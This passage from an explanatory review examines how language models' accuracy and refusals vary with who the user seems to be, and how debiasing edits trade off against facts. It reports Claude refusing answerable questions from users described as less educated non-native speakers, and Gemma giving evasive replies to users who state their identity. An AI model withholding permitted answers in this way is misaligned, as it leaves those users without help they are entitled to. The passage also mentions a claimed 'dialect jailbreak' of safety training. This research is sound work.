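A model can also be less accurate for some users than for others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each multiple-choice question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the user was described as having little education or being a non-native English speaker than when there was no description. The drop was generally largest when the user had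 both traits. On science exam questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's were not significant.

Claude refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt did not describe the user. The other two models did not refuse these users more often. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question's terminology seemed outside the user's experience in a small village, and that it did not want to mislead them by guessing. It answered such questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may lead models to withhold answers from people they might misinform, but they did not compare models before and after that training. The user descriptions were exaggerated, and the models are now old.

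People rarely describe themselves this way, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations may store the same information. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, they described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, they stated no identity and wrote the one-sentence instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English.

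Qwen never refused. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt instead of completing the sentence. The second row of the table is calculated from the paper's total.

| Prompt | Gemma's evasive replies, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (average) | 424 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
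| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the low numbers for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets around the model's safety training. The last three rows don't support this for African American English, which produced slightly more evasions than standard English. A simpler reading is that stating any identity makes Gemma evasive, and that saying one is Black makes it most evasive.

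The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The researchers measured how closely each reply resembled the Wikipedia text, and replies to users who said they were Black scored only 0.008 lower than replies to users who said they were White. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a true sentence can differ from Wikipedia's. In one example, both models referred vaguely to a former congressman's "legal trouble" when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but replies to dialect prompts mentioned his conviction or prison term.

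Dialect can have a larger effect when the whole question is written in it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect.

### Could abstention training widen the gaps?

Models are least reliable on facts that are rare in their training text, and some groups of people appear in it much less often than others. A model trained to abstain when unsure would therefore probably abstain more often on questions about those groups. The table gives invented results for 100 questions about a well-documented group and 100 about a poorly documented one, as right / wrong / abstained.

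| | Well documented | Poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 / 20 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| Model abstains when it lacks the fact | 72 / 5 / 23 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Model abstains on unfamiliar kinds of subject | 72 / 5 / 23 | 10 / 5 / 85 |

In the second row, the gap in errors shrinks from 40 points to 10, and each group loses a tenth of its right answers. People asking about the poorly documented group get fewer answers but far fewer falsehoods. In the third row, the model learns to abstain on a type of question, and the second group loses three quarters of its right answers. This is a real risk because, in Che and colleagues' experiments, abstention spread from hard questions to easy ones that the model could still answer when forced.

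After the training, whether a model abstains could also depend on who is asking, as Claude's reply to the villager did. Both effects are hypotheses. Testing them would require abstention rates and forced-answer accuracy for each group before and after training, and no published experiment seems to report these.

### Experiments that measure both

Stanford HAI says that training techniques aimed at one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". This sounds like direct evidence of a trade-off between factual accuracy and fairness, but the three studies behind it tested other things:

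- Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces. Adding noise to protect privacy reduced fairness and lowered accuracy by up to 33 points. Training for fairness worked on only one dataset, and reduced robustness and explainability on all four.
- Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models on accuracy, robustness and toxicity. Different models did best on different measures, but the researchers did not change any model.
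- Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied privacy methods for models that several institutions train together. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy lowered accuracy by 14.8 points and did more harm to hospitals with less data.

None of the studies measured both hallucination and bias in a language model before and after the same change. "Consistently" is also too strong for the first study, because training on more varied images improved accuracy and explainability with only minor losses in fairness and privacy.

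Comparisons between models can't show whether correcting one kind of error causes the other. In *HALF* (2025), closed models predicted legal judgments much more accurately than Llama models, but their results changed three to four times as much with the person's group. The Llama models' small group differences are weak evidence of fairness because their accuracy was so low, and the models differ in too many other ways to tell what caused either result.

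The closest experiment is an older one on editing models. *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on gender stereotypes and on true statements about the same groups. Its method, FAST, finds the layer that contributes most to a stereotyped answer and adds a small network there. Training brings the probabilities of the stereotyped statement and its opposite closer together, and penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

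| Model and method | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | Group facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.3 | 100% |
| BERT, eight earlier methods | 56.3 to 60.7 | 58–88% |
| BERT, FAST | 51.2 | 96% |
| Llama-2, original | 66.3 | 100% |
| Llama-2, FAST | 55.7 | 79% |

The earlier methods removed little of the stereotyping and lost between an eighth and two fifths of the facts. FAST removed more of the stereotyping and lost fewer facts, but it still lost about a fifth of them on Llama-2, the newer of the two models. The spacing of the scores suggests that the test had only a few dozen facts, so small differences mean little. Still, these results are better evidence than the prompt experiments are that debiasing a model's weights can make it less accurate about groups. The small MMLU losses from most activation edits don't rule this out, because MMLU tests general knowledge rather than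 facts about groups.

It can also be unclear what an edit should preserve. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the same method with the goal of making a nurse and a doctor equally likely to be a woman. Equal likelihood is a sensible default for a story about one nurse, but it is false as a description of the US workforce.

There seems to be no direct experiment on the opposite question, whether training for factual accuracy changes bias. Such training might reduce stereotyped guesses on unanswerable questions like those in ImplicitBBQ by teaching the model to abstain. But it might have no effect on the decisions of a hiring model that has to answer "yes" or "no", because that model can't abstain.
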